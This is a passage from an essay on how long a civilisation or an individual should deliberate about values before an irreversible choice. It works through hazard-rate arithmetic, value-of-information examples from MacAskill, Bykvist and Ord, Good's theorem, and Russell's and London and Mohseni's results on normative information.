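# How long to deliberate about values when waiting risks catastrophe

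## The choice between reflecting longer and committing

A civilisation that can make permanent choices about its future also has to decide when to make them. It can keep studying what is valuable, and perhaps discover that its present moral view is wrong, or it can act on the best view it has. But while it studies, a war, an engineered disease or some other disaster may take away its chance to act.

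*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay on how present events could shape the very long run, describes small spacecraft that could reach other stars. Each would carry an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival. By the essay's estimate, minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send these craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could hold them indefinitely. The machines would also build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, so a launch need not settle everything. But the designers might instead fix the AI's values permanently, perhaps because an AI that takes new instructions would take them from anyone who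 seized the transmitter.

A group that is ready to launch an AI could do so now or spend a hundred years debating what the AI should value. If the group launched now, it would tell the AI to care about humans and minds much like theirs. After a century of debate, its successors might conclude that far simpler minds can suffer too, including software processes that the AI will run in enormous numbers. In that case, waiting would avoid spreading suffering that nobody intended. But a disaster could happen during those hundred years, and the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. Someone with fewer scruples may also launch first.

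*Deliberation* is the time spent improving one's view of what is valuable before making a choice that nobody can undo. *Commitment* is making that choice, which ends deliberation.

### Four quantities

Most of the problem fits into four numbers:

- The *hazard rate*, h, is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe while deliberation goes on. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.
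- The *delay cost*, d, is the fraction of reachable cosmic resources lost for each year of waiting.
- The *error probability*, e, is the chance that a commitment made at a given time rests on mistaken values.
- The *learning rate*, k, is the proportional yearly fall in e. If e is 30% and k is 1%, a year of study brings e down to about 29.7%.

A civilisation faces each year's risk only if it has survived the years before, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. At a risk of 0.1% a year, it has a 99.9% chance of surviving one year and a 0.999 × 0.999 chance of surviving two. If the years are divided into ever shorter steps, the product becomes exp(−ht), where h is the hazard per year, t is the number of years waited, and exp(x) is 2.718… raised to the power x. For a century at 0.1% a year, this gives exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%.

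The formula applies only if the hazard h is constant and known. If h is unknown, surviving for a long time is evidence that it is low, and the chance of surviving a long wait is higher than the formula gives for the average hazard.

Comparing the two launch dates also requires *expected value*, the average of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A rescue with a 50% chance of saving 100 people and a 50% chance of saving no one has an expected value of 50 lives, which is higher than that of a rescue certain to save 40.

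Suppose a launch with the right values scores 1, and a launch with mistaken values, or a catastrophe before launch, scores 0. Suppose also that e is 30% today and k is 1% a year, leaving d aside for the moment. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates.) Launching now is worth 0.70. After a century of study, e falls to about 11%. If h is 0.1% a year, waiting that long is worth 0.905 × 0.89, or about 0.80, so the designers should wait. If h is instead 0.3%, the century-long wait is worth only 0.66, less than launching at once, and a thirty-year wait is slightly better than either, at 0.71. Since the best choice may be to wait for a limited time, the designers need a *stopping rule*, a rule for deciding whether to continue or commit given what they have learned so far.

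Scoring every commitment as right or mistaken is a large simplification. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes a similar all-or-nothing picture, in which likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. If a launch with mistaken values still achieves half of what was possible, then at the original hazard of 0.1% launching now is worth 0.85 and launching in a century about 0.855. The case for waiting almost disappears, even with the same danger and speed of learning.

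### What it means to be wrong about values

The error probability measures *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral view is right rather than about the facts. A diner may know exactly how a chicken lived and died and still not know whether eating it is wrong. Speaking of error assumes that there is a correct answer, which could be a moral truth or the view people would reach after enough reflection.

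Decision theorists have written far more about ignorance of facts than about uncertainty over one's own values, which London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe as underdeveloped as a formal topic. Their subject is somewhat narrower than moral uncertainty. They study an agent who works out in finer detail what it already cares about, and they do not claim that this brings the agent closer to a moral truth.

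The older theory still provides a useful measure, the *value of information*, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. In the launch example, an immediate, free and perfect moral answer would raise the expected value from 0.70 to 1, so its value of information is 0.30. This limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. With h at 0.1%, the chance of survival drops to 0.70 after about 357 years, so any longer wait has a lower expected value than deciding now, even if it produces a perfect answer.

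### Only removable hazard counts

A hazard is a reason to commit sooner only to the extent that committing would reduce it. The calculations so far have counted the whole hazard as a risk of waiting, which is correct only if committing would eliminate it, and usually it would not. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching an AI far more capable than people to operating on a patient with advanced heart disease, who runs a small risk every day that surgery is put off. That risk is a reason to operate soon because the operation would cure the disease, whereas the patient's risk of dying in a traffic accident is not, because it would remain after the operation.

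In symbols, let h be the yearly hazard before commitment and h₁ the yearly hazard that remains afterwards. If the civilisation commits after t years, its chance of still existing at a distant date T is exp(−ht) × exp(−h₁(T − t)), which equals exp(−h₁T) × exp(−(h − h₁)t). The first factor does not depend on t, so the effect of waiting t years depends only on h − h₁, the hazard that commitment would remove. If h is 0.1% and h₁ is 0.04%, a century of deliberation lowers the chance of long-run survival by about 6%. Using the full hazard h instead would give a reduction of almost 10%.

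In the launch example, the risk of an asteroid hitting Earth counts toward h − h₁, because settlements around other stars would survive the impact. The risk of a war that could break out among the settlers just as easily as on Earth cancels out. If the launch would create greater dangers than it removes, h − h₁ is negative and waiting is safer.

Bostrom's simplest model, which concerns individual deaths, has the same feature. In this model, m₀ is yearly mortality before a launch and m₁ is yearly mortality after a successful one. If life is equally good in both periods, the highest acceptable risk of a fatal launch is 1 − m₁/m₀, which is zero when a successful launch would not change mortality.

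The operation itself carries a separate risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the standard terms. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates the longer one stays in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from the transition to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The hazard h is a state risk. The chance of launching with the wrong values is closer to a step risk, which the civilisation takes once, at commitment, and hopes to reduce beforehand.

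When a civilisation can remove a hazard without settling its values, for instance by building better defences against disease, it should do so and carry on deliberating, because such a hazard is no reason to commit. This is the idea behind the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity, having made itself safe, studies what is valuable before making irreversible choices. In a passage of *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes "existential security" the condition for it. Reaching safety first matters a great deal because the proposed lengths run from centuries to a million years, and at a steady risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about one in 22,000. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object that to become that safe, humanity would almost certainly have to make large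 irreversible decisions about global governance or space settlement, which are among the things it was supposed to reflect on first. If they are right, much of the hazard can be removed only by making some of those decisions before the reflection begins.

### Lock-in during the wait

Deliberation can also end without anyone deciding to end it. *Lock-in* is a state in which values or institutions have become permanent, whether or not anyone chose them. In the launch example, the designers' commitment locks in their values across the galaxy. But lock-in can also happen while they deliberate, if a rival launches its own craft or if many groups claim star systems on a finders-keepers basis until none are left. The result would be just as permanent, even though nobody had judged it to be best.

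On Earth, a government could entrench itself gradually. Forethought describes one secure enough to stay in power for ten years, which uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure another forty. Advanced AI would help such a government. It could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still follow the constitution.

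"Lock-in" is hard to define precisely. Forethought points out that some of the central cases involve rulers who could change course at any time but never will, even though the word suggests that escape is impossible. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. Lock-in in this sense comes in degrees, and permanence in practice probably does too.

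Lock-in complicates the arithmetic. A lock-in that destroys most of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe, so its yearly chance is part of h. A milder one, under tolerable but unexamined values, ends deliberation without ending civilisation, and a model with only h leaves it out. Waiting can also require action. *How to make the future better*, a companion to Forethought's essay, suggests delaying widespread space settlement to keep options open, but such a delay holds only if everyone capable of launching agrees or submits to it.

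### Whose losses count

Almost no one alive today would survive a century-long wait, so how bad the wait would be depends on whose interests count. The *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The *impersonal view* also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on our choices. Most of the good that a wiser launch would do goes to minds that will exist only because of the launch. This good can outweigh everything else on the impersonal view, but it counts for almost nothing on the person-affecting view, where what matters is whether existing people die while waiting for something that would have saved them. Bostrom, who adopts the person-affecting view for his paper, puts current deaths at 170,000 a day.

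### Where the formal work comes from

The mathematics for weighing longer reflection against commitment comes from decision theory, economics and studies of AI timing, and little of it was written about moral deliberation. London and Mohseni come closest, with a model of an agent that refines its values in steps. They prove that if each step has the same fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next step's expected gain is at least as large as its cost. The result does not account for the possibility that the agent dies while refining its values.

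*On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models an agent working to a deadline, such as an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone before her money runs out. She divides her effort between "doing", which means pursuing an initial idea that may be fundamentally flawed, and "thinking", which means looking for an alternative that will itself take time to put into practice. If she is optimistic and has plenty of time, she starts by doing, turns to thinking when no solution comes, and returns to the original idea if the deadline gets close and she has found nothing better. One lesson for values is that a better view is useless if it arrives too late to act on. Much of the rest doesn't carry over, because the entrepreneur knows her deadline and can tell when she has succeeded.

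Work on AI timing has the structure that best fits this question, though there was little of it until recently. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that researchers had put significant effort into forecasting when superintelligent AI would arrive, but apparently much less into which arrival date would be best. Bostrom lists several relevant economic models. In one from 2024, Charles Jones asks how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's own model, the chance of a disastrous launch falls as safety research advances, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime.

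Replacing "the AI is unsafe" with "the values are mistaken" turns a timing model of this kind into a model of moral deliberation. This substitution is harder to justify than to write down, because engineers can test a system and watch its failures become rarer, but nobody has a comparable test for moral error. As a result, k, the number on which the case for waiting depends, is also the hardest of the four to measure.

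## How long a student should study ethics before choosing a career

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calculates the value of information, or how much an answer about values would be worth, for a student and for a charitable foundation. This calculation doesn't require knowing how fast people learn about values.

They introduce the method with the example of Jonny, who has fifty ice-cream cones and can reserve a beach stall for a day for $10. If the day is sunny, he sells every cone at a $1 profit and ends the day $40 ahead. If it rains, he sells none and loses the $10. If sun and rain are equally likely, reserving the stall has an expected value of $15, so he should reserve it. A perfect forecast would save him $10 if it rained and change nothing if it did not. With a 50% chance of rain, he should be willing to pay up to $5 for the forecast.

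*Moral information*, in the book's sense, is any argument, experience, intuition or other thing that ought to change how strongly a person believes some fundamental moral claim. MacAskill and colleagues value it in the same way as Jonny's forecast. They score each option by its *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing it on a given moral view. They then take the expected value across moral views, using the person's *credence*, or degree of belief, in each view as its probability.

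### Sophie's forty years

Sophie comes from a poor family and has won a scholarship to a top university. As a charity worker, she would save 100 lives in developing countries but could give nothing back to her family. As a lawyer, she would improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each, which the book treats as equivalent to saving 6.6 of them. She is 95% confident that a benefit to her family matters 100 times as much as the same benefit to strangers, and 5% confident in the impartial view that the two matter equally.

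One unit is the value of saving a stranger on the view that favours family. Saving a relative is worth 100 units on both views, so saving a stranger is also worth 100 on the impartial view.

| Career | If family matters 100 times as much (95%) | If everyone matters equally (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 660 | 660 | 660 |
| Charity worker | 100 | 10,000 | 595 |

On her present beliefs, Sophie should become a lawyer. Suppose she could learn for certain which view is right by studying ethics. There is a 95% chance that she would learn that family matters more and go into law anyway, gaining nothing. There is a 5% chance that she would switch careers and gain 10,000 − 660, or 9,340 units. The expected gain is 5% of 9,340, or 467 units.

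A legal career produces 16.5 units a year, so 467 units equal 28.3 years of legal work. Sophie could give up that many years to study if she still had a full forty-year career afterwards. If she has only forty years in total, she should study for at most 28.3/(28.3 + 40), or 41.4%, of them, which is a little over 16 years. Once she knows the answer, a full career has an expected value of 660 + 467 = 1,127 units. The 58.6% that remains after studying is therefore worth 660 units, the same as starting law at once.

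Sophie's plan has only a 5% chance of being mistaken, whereas the designers in the launch example had a 30% chance of being wrong. Yet she should give up more for a perfect answer than they should, 41.4% against 30%, because her mistake would lose so much. If the impartial view is right, charity work does about fifteen times as much good as law, and she would miss nearly all of it. The error probability e doesn't measure the size of that loss.

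### Value and price

Sophie should spend at most sixteen years finding the answer, but how long she needs to study depends on how long it takes to find. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years, and another decade of study might then add too little to be worth the time.

MacAskill and colleagues give two reasons why sixteen years may be too long. First, people often do more good late in their careers, when they have experience and influence, and a student who starts late loses some of those later years. Sophie should therefore study until she has given up 41.4% of her potential impact, which may take fewer than sixteen years. Second, she may lose career options if she studies for too long, just as a civilisation could lose options if others settle the stars while it deliberates.

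Long study could still be worthwhile despite the late-career effect. Suppose that 80% of a person's impact would normally come in the second half of her career, and that studying for the first half of her working life would make her later work ten times as valuable. Starting late, she would have time only for the early half of a normal career, which accounts for 20% of her original impact. But that work would be ten times as valuable, so she would do twice as much good as she would have without the study.

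### When the answer may be wrong

Sophie's calculation assumes that study ends in certainty, which is unrealistic for any disputed moral question. The book's other main case shows how much this assumption matters. The leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. If she gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets, it will produce one extra year of very high-quality human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. If she spends it on campaigns against battery cages, 380 million hens will live cage-free for about a year each. She is 99% certain that this has no value, but has 1% credence that each cage-free hen is worth a hundredth of a human year, which would make the grant worth 3.8 million human years. The expected value of the campaigns is therefore 38,000 human years, less than the 100,000 from the nets, so she should fund the nets.

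A perfect answer has a 1% chance of switching her choice to the hens, which would gain 3.7 million years, so its expected value is 37,000 years. At $100 a year, she should pay up to $3.7 million for it on top of her $10 million, or 27% of the total. MacAskill (2014) used different invented figures in an earlier version of the case, in *Normative Uncertainty*, and got 38%.

Suppose instead that she consults the philosophical literature and believes that the majority opinion among philosophers is right 90% of the time. The literature could favour the hens in two ways:

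- The hens matter and the philosophers are right. The chance of this is 1% × 90%, or 0.9%.
- The hens do not matter and the philosophers are wrong. The chance of this is 99% × 10%, or 9.9%.

Together these come to 10.8%. If the literature favours the hens, her credence that they matter should rise from 1% to 0.9/10.8, or 8.3%. She would still think they probably don't matter, but 8.3% of 3.8 million years is more than three times what the nets would provide, so she would switch. Averaged over its possible conclusions, consulting the literature is worth about $2.3 million. MacAskill and colleagues put this at 18.5% of a fixed budget, although their figures come to nearly 19%.

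If the philosophers are right 75% of the time, a favourable verdict raises her credence to 2.9%. The hen grant is then worth slightly more than the nets, and consulting the literature is worth about $300,000, or 2.9% of a fixed budget. If they are right 70% of the time, a favourable verdict raises her credence to 2.3%, and the hen grant is worth about 87,000 years, less than the nets.

At this point the information has no value, because she would fund the nets whatever she read. A favourable verdict would more than double her credence in the hens, but not raise it enough to change her decision. The book does not give the exact threshold, but it can be calculated from its numbers. The hens are the better choice only if her credence exceeds 100,000/3,800,000, or 2.63%, and a favourable verdict raises it that far only if the philosophers are right at least 72.8% of the time.

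The threshold applies to a single consultation. Suppose she can consult two independent sources, each right 70% of the time. If both favour the hens, her credence rises to 5.2% and she should switch. By the book's method, the two opinions together are worth about $920,000, although either one alone is worth nothing. A civilisation that asked each year whether one more year of study could change its plans might therefore stop too early. The stopping rule that London and Mohseni derive would not prevent this, because it assumes that each further gain is smaller than the last, and here the first opinion adds nothing while the second adds value. This result depends on the sources being independent, and philosophers who read one another may well not be.

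MacAskill and colleagues also assume that study errs equally often in both directions, and they leave open whether philosophical argument does. The foundation loses 990 human years for each extra percentage point in the rate of false alarms, but 370 for each extra point in the rate of missed truths. False alarms do more damage because the leader starts out almost sure that the hens do not matter, so there are many more chances for her to be misled than to miss a truth.

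### Judging one's own reliability

Someone deciding whether to study ethics needs to know whether her own reflection is more like the 90% source or the 70% one. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at her past. She can count the months she has spent on ethics and the times she changed her mind, then estimate how much each change improved the expected value of her decisions. A beginner can use other people's records instead.

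MacAskill and colleagues credit the philosopher Christian Tarsney with the objection that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence. A reader who adopts the view of each new book, for example, changes her mind often but may learn little. They accept that people probably overreact to new moral arguments, but reply that overconfidence also stops people from changing their minds when they should, as do self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. They add that study exposes people to more arguments, and that philosophers are much more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat.

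The reply shows that past changes of mind could understate learning as well as overstate it, but it does not measure how reliable those changes are. More arguments help only a person who can judge them. The difference between philosophers and the public may arise partly because people who already worry about animals are drawn to ethics. For its calculation, the foundation needs to know how often someone's views changed in the right direction, but a record of changed views shows only how often they changed.

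How much a person can hope to learn from studying ethics also depends on what makes a moral answer right. MacAskill argues in his thesis that if the right answer is what she would value after full reflection, she should be more hopeful of finding it, which makes study more valuable. The drawback, he notes, is that her answer may not be right for anyone else. This matters more for a civilisation than for Sophie, because a civilisation that reflects together has to commit to one plan for everybody.

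The method also assumes that people should choose by averaging choiceworthiness across moral views. London and Mohseni prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions, but Russell's *The Value of Normative Information* (2021) gives a case in which someone following the averaging rule would not consult an infallible adviser.

### Comparing stakes across moral views

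The sixteen-year figure for Sophie depends on the book's assumption that benefits to her family have the same value on both moral views. Becoming impartial therefore raises the value of saving a stranger from 1 unit to 100, the same as for a family member. But she could also become impartial by lowering the value of saving a family member to that of saving a stranger.

Elsewhere in the book, MacAskill and colleagues discuss this choice for animals. A person who comes to think that humans and animals matter equally may conclude that animals matter much more than she had supposed, or that humans matter much less. They regard these as different moral theories and allow a person to have some credence in each. They do not rework Sophie's case on the alternative assumption, which is that saving a stranger is worth 1 unit on both views. On that assumption, charity work is worth 100 units either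 way, while law is worth 660 units if family matters more and only 6.6 if it does not. Discovering that the impartial view is right would then gain her 93.4 units instead of 9,340. The most she should spend on study falls from 41.4% of her career to 0.7%, which is less than four months.

The facts about her family and the strangers are the same in both versions, and so is her 95% confidence. If she divides the remaining 5% equally between the two kinds of impartiality, the limit is about 27%, because the version with higher stakes dominates the average. MacAskill and colleagues find this dominance somewhat plausible, but they worry about it when the credence in the high-stakes version is very small, since a remote possibility would then determine the decision just because so much would be at stake if it were true.

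### A civilisation with Sophie's stakes

The book doesn't convert these figures into a waiting time for a civilisation, but we can do so with the calculation that gave the launch designers a limit of 357 years. Suppose that a civilisation's present plan is worth 660 units and that a perfect moral answer would raise its expected value to 1,127. As in the launch example, a catastrophe leaves it with nothing and committing removes the hazard. If the annual hazard is h, waiting t years for the answer is at least as good as committing now when exp(−ht) × 1,127 is at least 660. The civilisation should therefore accept up to a 41.4% chance of losing everything. The cumulative risk reaches that level after about 535 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, or 178 years at 0.3%.

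These figures are upper limits. A civilisation that waited 535 years for a perfect answer would do no better than one that committed at the start. If the answer arrived after fifty years, waiting would be worth 1,072 units, compared with the 660 available today. How long it should wait depends on how quickly understanding improves, which Sophie's case doesn't specify. Any loss of reachable galaxies would lower the limits further.

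The ceiling is also lower when the answer is imperfect. The table applies the book's method, with its original assumption about the value of family, at several levels of reliability. The last column gives the longest worthwhile wait for a civilisation with Sophie's stakes and a hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Chance that study gives the right answer | Foundation's limit (share of budget) | Sophie's limit (share of career) | Civilisation's limit (years) |
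|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 41% | 535 |
| 90% | 19% | 36% | 442 |
| 75% | 2.9% | 25% | 285 |
| 70% | 0 | 20% | 226 |
| 60% | 0 | 9% | 97 |

Sophie gains from evidence that is useless to the foundation because her two careers are so close in value, at 660 and 595 units. Any source that is right more than about 53% of the time can shift her beliefs enough to reverse her choice. Similarly, a civilisation torn between two plans could benefit from fairly unreliable reflection, while one that strongly favours a single plan would need better evidence to make waiting worthwhile. Under the alternative assumption about impartiality, even a perfect answer would justify waiting only about seven years.

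A civilisation may also have reason to be more cautious than Sophie, because it risks its whole future while she gives up sixteen years for certain. These are equivalent only if the civilisation is neutral about risk, so that a 41.4% chance of losing everything is exactly as bad as the certain loss of 41.4%. Expected utility theory does not itself require neutrality about risks to moral value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. In Sophie's original case, a law career is worth 660 units on either view, so committing now is the safe option, and a risk-averse civilisation would set its limit below 41.4%.

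MacAskill's thesis includes one case about humanity as a whole. Suppose people are 80% sure that creating new lives is bad and 20% sure that it is equally good, and that 200 trillion people will live in future if humanity survives. Extinction then looks like the better outcome. But suppose 300 years of research would settle the question. About 30 billion people would live during that time, so if each life counts as one unit, the expected harm of waiting is 24 billion units. The 20% chance of discovering that new lives are good is worth 40 trillion units, more than 1,600 times as much. MacAskill concludes that even people who think extinction would be good have strong reason to prevent it in the near term.

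His calculation includes no yearly risk of catastrophe. A risk of 0.1% a year would lower the 40 trillion by about 26% over the 300 years, which would not change the conclusion. Waiting is so safe in this case because an early catastrophe would only bring about what the people already favour. For designers ready to launch, a catastrophe would destroy what they currently value, so the same risk would give them about a 26% chance of losing everything they hoped to achieve.

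## Whether it always pays to learn moral truths

The limits calculated so far, including the sixteen years that Sophie could give up to study ethics, assume that a correct moral answer is worth having if getting it requires no sacrifice. I. J. Good's theorem supports that assumption for facts about the world. Philosophers have also proved results about learning what to value or how to choose, and some support the assumption while others count against it.

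### Good's theorem and its conditions

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, sum up the theorem as advice to look before you leap if looking is free. "Free" here means that looking takes no money, time or other resources and forgoes no opportunities. Their example is a bet on a horse called Red Rum, in which the gambler wins or loses a dollar. Suppose the horse has a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster offers a free forecast, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A good forecast raises the horse's chance to 70%, and a bad one lowers it to 30%. A gambler who listens will bet only after a good forecast, when the bet is worth 40 cents, so listening is worth 20 cents on average. If the forecast were uninformative, listening would neither help nor harm her.

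The proof rests on the same idea. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the cases that might turn out to be true, while someone who learns first can pick the best act for each case. In the compact version given by Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, P(E) is the probability of learning E, and EU(A|E) is the expected utility of act A given E:

- Choosing now is worth the maximum, over all acts A, of the sum of P(E) × EU(A|E).
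- Learning first is worth the sum of P(E) × the maximum of EU(A|E).

An average of maximums can never be smaller than the maximum of the averages, so learning first is never worse. Good was not the first to make this argument. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The theorem applies only if the agent maximises expected utility, updates her beliefs by the standard rules of probability, and is certain that she will still do both after learning. Learning must also leave the options themselves unchanged. Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first read a free summary that names the villain. She should refuse the summary, because knowing the plot would spoil the novel. The same condition would fail if a civilisation's rivals launched early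 because they saw it deliberating.

The agent must also be able to tell what she has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand and sixty unmarked positions. An observer who looks at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. She can bet that the hand is on an odd number or that it is on an even one, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way at every other position, so she does better not to look and to buy neither bet. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this description of her evidence. But moral reflection could easily be inexact in a similar way, since a person persuaded by an argument often cannot say how much it should have changed her view.

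*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to uncertain evidence, so learning need not end in certainty for the result to hold. Imprecise beliefs are a bigger problem. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible decision rules now available for them. Sophie puts an exact probability on a moral view, but few people could honestly do so.

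### Rita and the oracle

Russell tests whether the theorem extends to *normative information*, information about how one ought to choose or what one ought to value. In his example, Rita owns a sticker worth 32 units of utility to her. She can keep it or trade it for a coin toss that wins her a coffee mug worth 96 units on heads and nothing on tails.

Rita doesn't know whether it is rational to be averse to risk. On the standard theory, a gamble is worth its expected utility, so the coin toss is worth 48 units and she should take it. The alternative is *risk-weighted expected utility*, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends. It starts with the worst possible result and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. In Rita's version, the function squares the chance. The toss is then worth 0 + (1/2)² × 96, or 24 units, and she should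 keep the sticker. She gives each theory a 50% chance of being correct.

An oracle offers to tell her, free of charge, which theory is correct. She would then follow that theory. The table shows what she would get in four equally likely cases.

| Option | Standard theory correct, heads | Standard theory correct, tails | Risk-averse theory correct, heads | Risk-averse theory correct, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
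| Gamble | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 96 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Under the standard theory, asking is worth the average of its four results, or 40 units. She has a 3/4 chance of getting at least 32 units and a 1/4 chance of getting another 64. The risk-averse theory squares these chances, so asking is worth (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64, or 22 units.

| Option | Standard theory | Risk-averse theory | Average | Each theory counted only where it is correct |
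|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Rita should not ask the oracle under either theory. She should simply gamble under the standard theory, because the oracle might persuade her to pass. She should simply pass under the risk-averse theory, because asking might lead her to gamble, and not knowing whether she will gamble is a further risk. Asking ranks below gambling under both theories, so any rule that follows them wherever they agree implies that she should not ask. Averaging the theories' scores puts asking last.

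Good's theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover Rita, because it applies only to people who are certain that they will go on maximising expected utility, and she might learn that she shouldn't. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, also finds that information about decision theories is not always valuable. A person might learn that a pessimistic theory is correct, and so that all her options are worse than she thought, without learning anything that changes which is best.

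### Counting each theory only where it is correct

Russell does not immediately conclude that Rita should refuse. Asking scores low on the standard theory because, if she is told to be risk-averse, she will pass up a gamble worth 48 units on that theory. But she will be told this only if the standard theory is wrong, so its valuation of those cases should not count.

His repair, *expected conditional choiceworthiness*, scores an option by each theory only in the cases where that theory is correct. If the standard theory is correct, asking leads Rita to gamble, which scores 48. If the risk-averse theory is correct, asking leads her to pass, which scores 32. The average is 40, compared with 36 for gambling at once, so she should ask, and she should be willing to give up as much as 4 units for the answer. Sophie's figure of sixteen years also depends on this scoring method. If options were also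 scored by each moral view in the cases where that view is false, a free and perfect answer would be worth about 657 units to her, slightly less than the 660 from going straight into law.

Russell proves that the connection is general. To favour consulting such an oracle whenever the answer could matter, a rule for choosing under normative uncertainty must combine the theories' conditional verdicts and let every live theory at least break ties. A civilisation that valued moral learning in this sense could not simply act on the moral view it thought most likely. If it also valued incomplete answers, which are all it is likely to get, its rule would have to add up a score from each theory.

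This has a drawback, which Russell shows with a second character, Rico. Rico is undecided between the same two theories and counts each only where it is correct. He can keep 23 units for certain or take a gamble. If the standard theory is correct, the gamble also yields 23 units. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the outcome depends on two coin tosses. Tails on the first toss yields 32 units, heads then heads yields 96, and heads then tails yields nothing.

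By the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth 22 units, so Rico should keep his 23. But suppose he can see the first toss for free before deciding. If it lands tails, the gamble is worth 32 units. If it lands heads, the gamble becomes an even chance of 96 units, which is worth 24. He would gamble in both cases, and he now thinks gambling is worse than keeping his 23, so by this theory he should refuse to look at the coin.

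Rico's willingness to learn from an oracle about rationality makes him refuse a free fact about a coin. The conflict arises for anyone who thinks risk-aversion might be rational, even if it is not. Russell suggests three responses. One could stop insisting that normative information is always worth having, accept that empirical information sometimes is not, or take the conflict as support for theories that allow people to avoid information. He calls the conflict puzzling and does not choose among the three responses.

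The conflict affects only some of the questions a civilisation might deliberate about. Russell notes that both kinds of information can always be valuable if people disagree only about how good various outcomes are. The designers who wonder whether simple minds matter have this kind of uncertainty. Their problem becomes more like Rico's if they also wonder how much risk it is right to take with the whole future.

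### Refining values one already has

London and Mohseni offer a more encouraging result, a theorem that refining one's values has strictly positive expected utility. They introduce the idea with an example in which an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild. Each sees two options, sharing the orange or fighting for all of it. Both seem equally good, because any division gives one person only what it takes from the other.

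They then think about why they want the orange. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, to flavour pastries. "Sharing" turns out to cover several different acts. Both do better than they expected from sharing if the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, and worse if they divide it the other way round.

In the model, a refinement step splits an act A into two finer versions, worth u₁ and u₂. The weight q is the probability that someone who chose A without distinguishing them would end up with the first. The theorem needs two main assumptions:

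- The *refinement reflection principle* requires the agent's present valuation of A to equal the valuation she expects to have after refining it, averaged over everything she might discover. If she expected reflection to lower her opinion of A on average, she should have lowered it already.
- *Refinement uncertainty* requires her to give some positive probability to the two versions differing in value.

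The proof starts with the act the agent currently thinks best. By the reflection principle, its present value is the expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂. After refining the act, she can choose the better version, which is worth the larger of u₁ and u₂. The larger of two different numbers exceeds a weighted average of them. Since she thinks the versions may differ in value, her expected gain is positive.

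This result is stronger than Good's guarantee that free information does no harm, since harmless information can still be worth nothing. For example, a philosophical source that was right 70% of the time was worth nothing to the foundation, because no verdict from it would have changed the grant. Refinement always has some value because it gives the agent new options. She previously had to choose a whole bundle, and she can now choose the best thing in it. The proof therefore requires that both versions be available to her. The arborist can have the fruit only if the baker agrees, and agreement is easy here because they want different parts.

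London and Mohseni extend the argument to bargaining. When two people turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing, both can expect a better deal, and the gains grow as their priorities diverge. If each cares about only one part, and those parts are different, each can get all of what matters to them instead of half. Groups claiming star systems might make similar gains if some wanted places to live and others wanted places left untouched, but they would gain little if they all wanted the same thing from the same stars. The result for head-on contests also fails if the players are sure that one side's gain will remain the other's loss, as in chess.

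Refinement can sometimes settle a moral dilemma without anyone deciding how much each value counts. A person torn between honesty and compassion may find a way to tell the truth that is also the kindest thing to do. London and Mohseni prove only that this has some chance of happening, if the agent's uncertainty allows for such an option.

### How far the two results conflict

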